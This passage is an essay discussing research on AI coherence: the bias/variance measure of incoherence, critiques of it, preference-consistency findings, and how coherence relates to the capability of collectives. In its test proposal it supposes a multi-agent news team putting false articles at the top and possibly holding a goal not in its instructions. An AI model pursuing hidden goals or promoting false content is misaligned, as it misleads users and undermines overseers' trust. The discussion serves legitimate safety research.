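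Many collectives grow by dividing work instead. An engineer designs a part, a buyer orders the steel for it and a factory makes it, so each step builds on the last. This is more like one model taking a long series of actions. Hägele and colleagues note that variance usually accumulates over such a series unless something corrects it, and that averaging is often impractical because actions in the world are hard to reverse. A company, for example, can't launch a product 32 times and average the results. A collective that grows by lengthening its chains of work may therefore become less coherent, unless it also gets better at checking its work.

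Researchers could test this by giving the same team the same task many times. If Shen and colleagues' news team put false articles at the top in every run, the fault would be bias, and the team might have a goal that was not in its instructions. If it did so in only one run in ten, the fault would be mostly variance, and an accident would be the better explanation.

### What the measure leaves out

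The table's first and last rows illustrate two objections in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. A broken model that always returns the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. A system that almost never fails can count as highly incoherent, because nearly all of its tiny error may be variance, yet it could still be very good at pursuing a goal.

Sohl-Dickstein concedes the case of the broken model but defends the measure in the other case, because he thinks a system with low bias would be safer. If it sometimes pursued a goal it hadn't been trained to pursue, it would be unlikely to keep that goal across runs or over a long period. He makes an exception for systems whose training rewarded the wrong goal.

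A collective whose goal varies between runs may still keep the same goal within each run. A country that held a single lottery and always served the winning citizen's goal might pursue a different goal if its history ran again, but its goal would never change within one history. A real government or company has only one history, so consistency over time matters more for the stability claim than consistency across repetitions. In a comment on the critique, one of the paper's authors accepts that they studied only "cross-sample error-consistency" and that consistency within a single run is a separate question. The researchers have since adopted the term "error-incoherence".

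Variation can also be deliberate. Another commenter points out that acting at random is the best strategy in many games. A tax office might choose which firms to audit by lottery so that none can predict a visit. Its choices would differ each time but serve the same goal. The choice of firms would look incoherent, so a researcher would have to measure the tax the office collects instead.

Kinne (2026) describes a different problem in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*: a system's answers can stay consistent while gradually becoming less accurate. Researchers would see this as bias if they knew the right answers, but outside a benchmark they often do not. Kinne has a commercial interest in the subject because she founded a company with a method for detecting such drift. Her point still applies to collectives such as the fishing cooperative that overfished for years because of a mistaken belief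 about its stocks.

### Preferences that fit together

Other researchers study coherence by asking models to choose between options. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models gave more consistent answers and that a utility function predicted their choices better. In the largest models, the chance that preferences formed a cycle fell below 1%. This supports the expectation that systems become more coherent as they grow more capable.

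*Incoherent Values?* (2026) questions whether such preferences extend to new cases, and finds that reasoning matters more than size. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3% for coherence and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%. With reasoning off, they scored 54.1% and 41.3%. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) concludes that coherence improves with scale and with training aimed at it, but that a model's persona still drifts over long sessions.

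These findings are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues, because a model can have consistent preferences and still make scattered errors on hard tasks. They also reveal little about groups. In Condorcet's example, three voters each have a consistent ranking, but their majority preferences form a cycle.

### Less coherent but more capable

A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* observes that the survey's three versions of the coherence question also differ in meaning. Asking whether one utility function explains an entity's behaviour favours entities with simple goals, such as thermostats. Asking whether an entity undermines itself tests whether its parts work against each other. A government that runs schools, courts and hospitals has complicated goals but need not be undermining itself. It would be undermining itself if it paid farmers to grow tobacco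 and also paid for advertisements against smoking.

Another commenter thinks Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is much more capable. He suggests distinguishing relative coherence from absolute coherence. Relative coherence is how well a system uses its parts compared with how well it could use them, while absolute coherence is its ability to make many parts work together at all. A large company may waste a larger share of its effort than a small one and still coordinate far more people.

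In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein proposed that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If a company's ten employees put 90% of their work toward a common aim, the company gets the work of nine people. If it grows to 100,000 employees and the fraction drops to 30%, it gets the work of 30,000. Lower coherence therefore does not prevent a collective from pursuing a goal effectively, and it is weak evidence that the collective has lost the goal it had when it was small.

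Higher coherence does not guarantee that a collective has kept its goal either. The hospital can move money between wards without changing its aim, because both treatments give patients more years of life. The government's two policies, however, serve different aims. Ending either the subsidy or the advertisements would stop the waste and make the government equally coherent. Which aim it gives up depends on whether the farmers or the health ministry have more influence over the decision.
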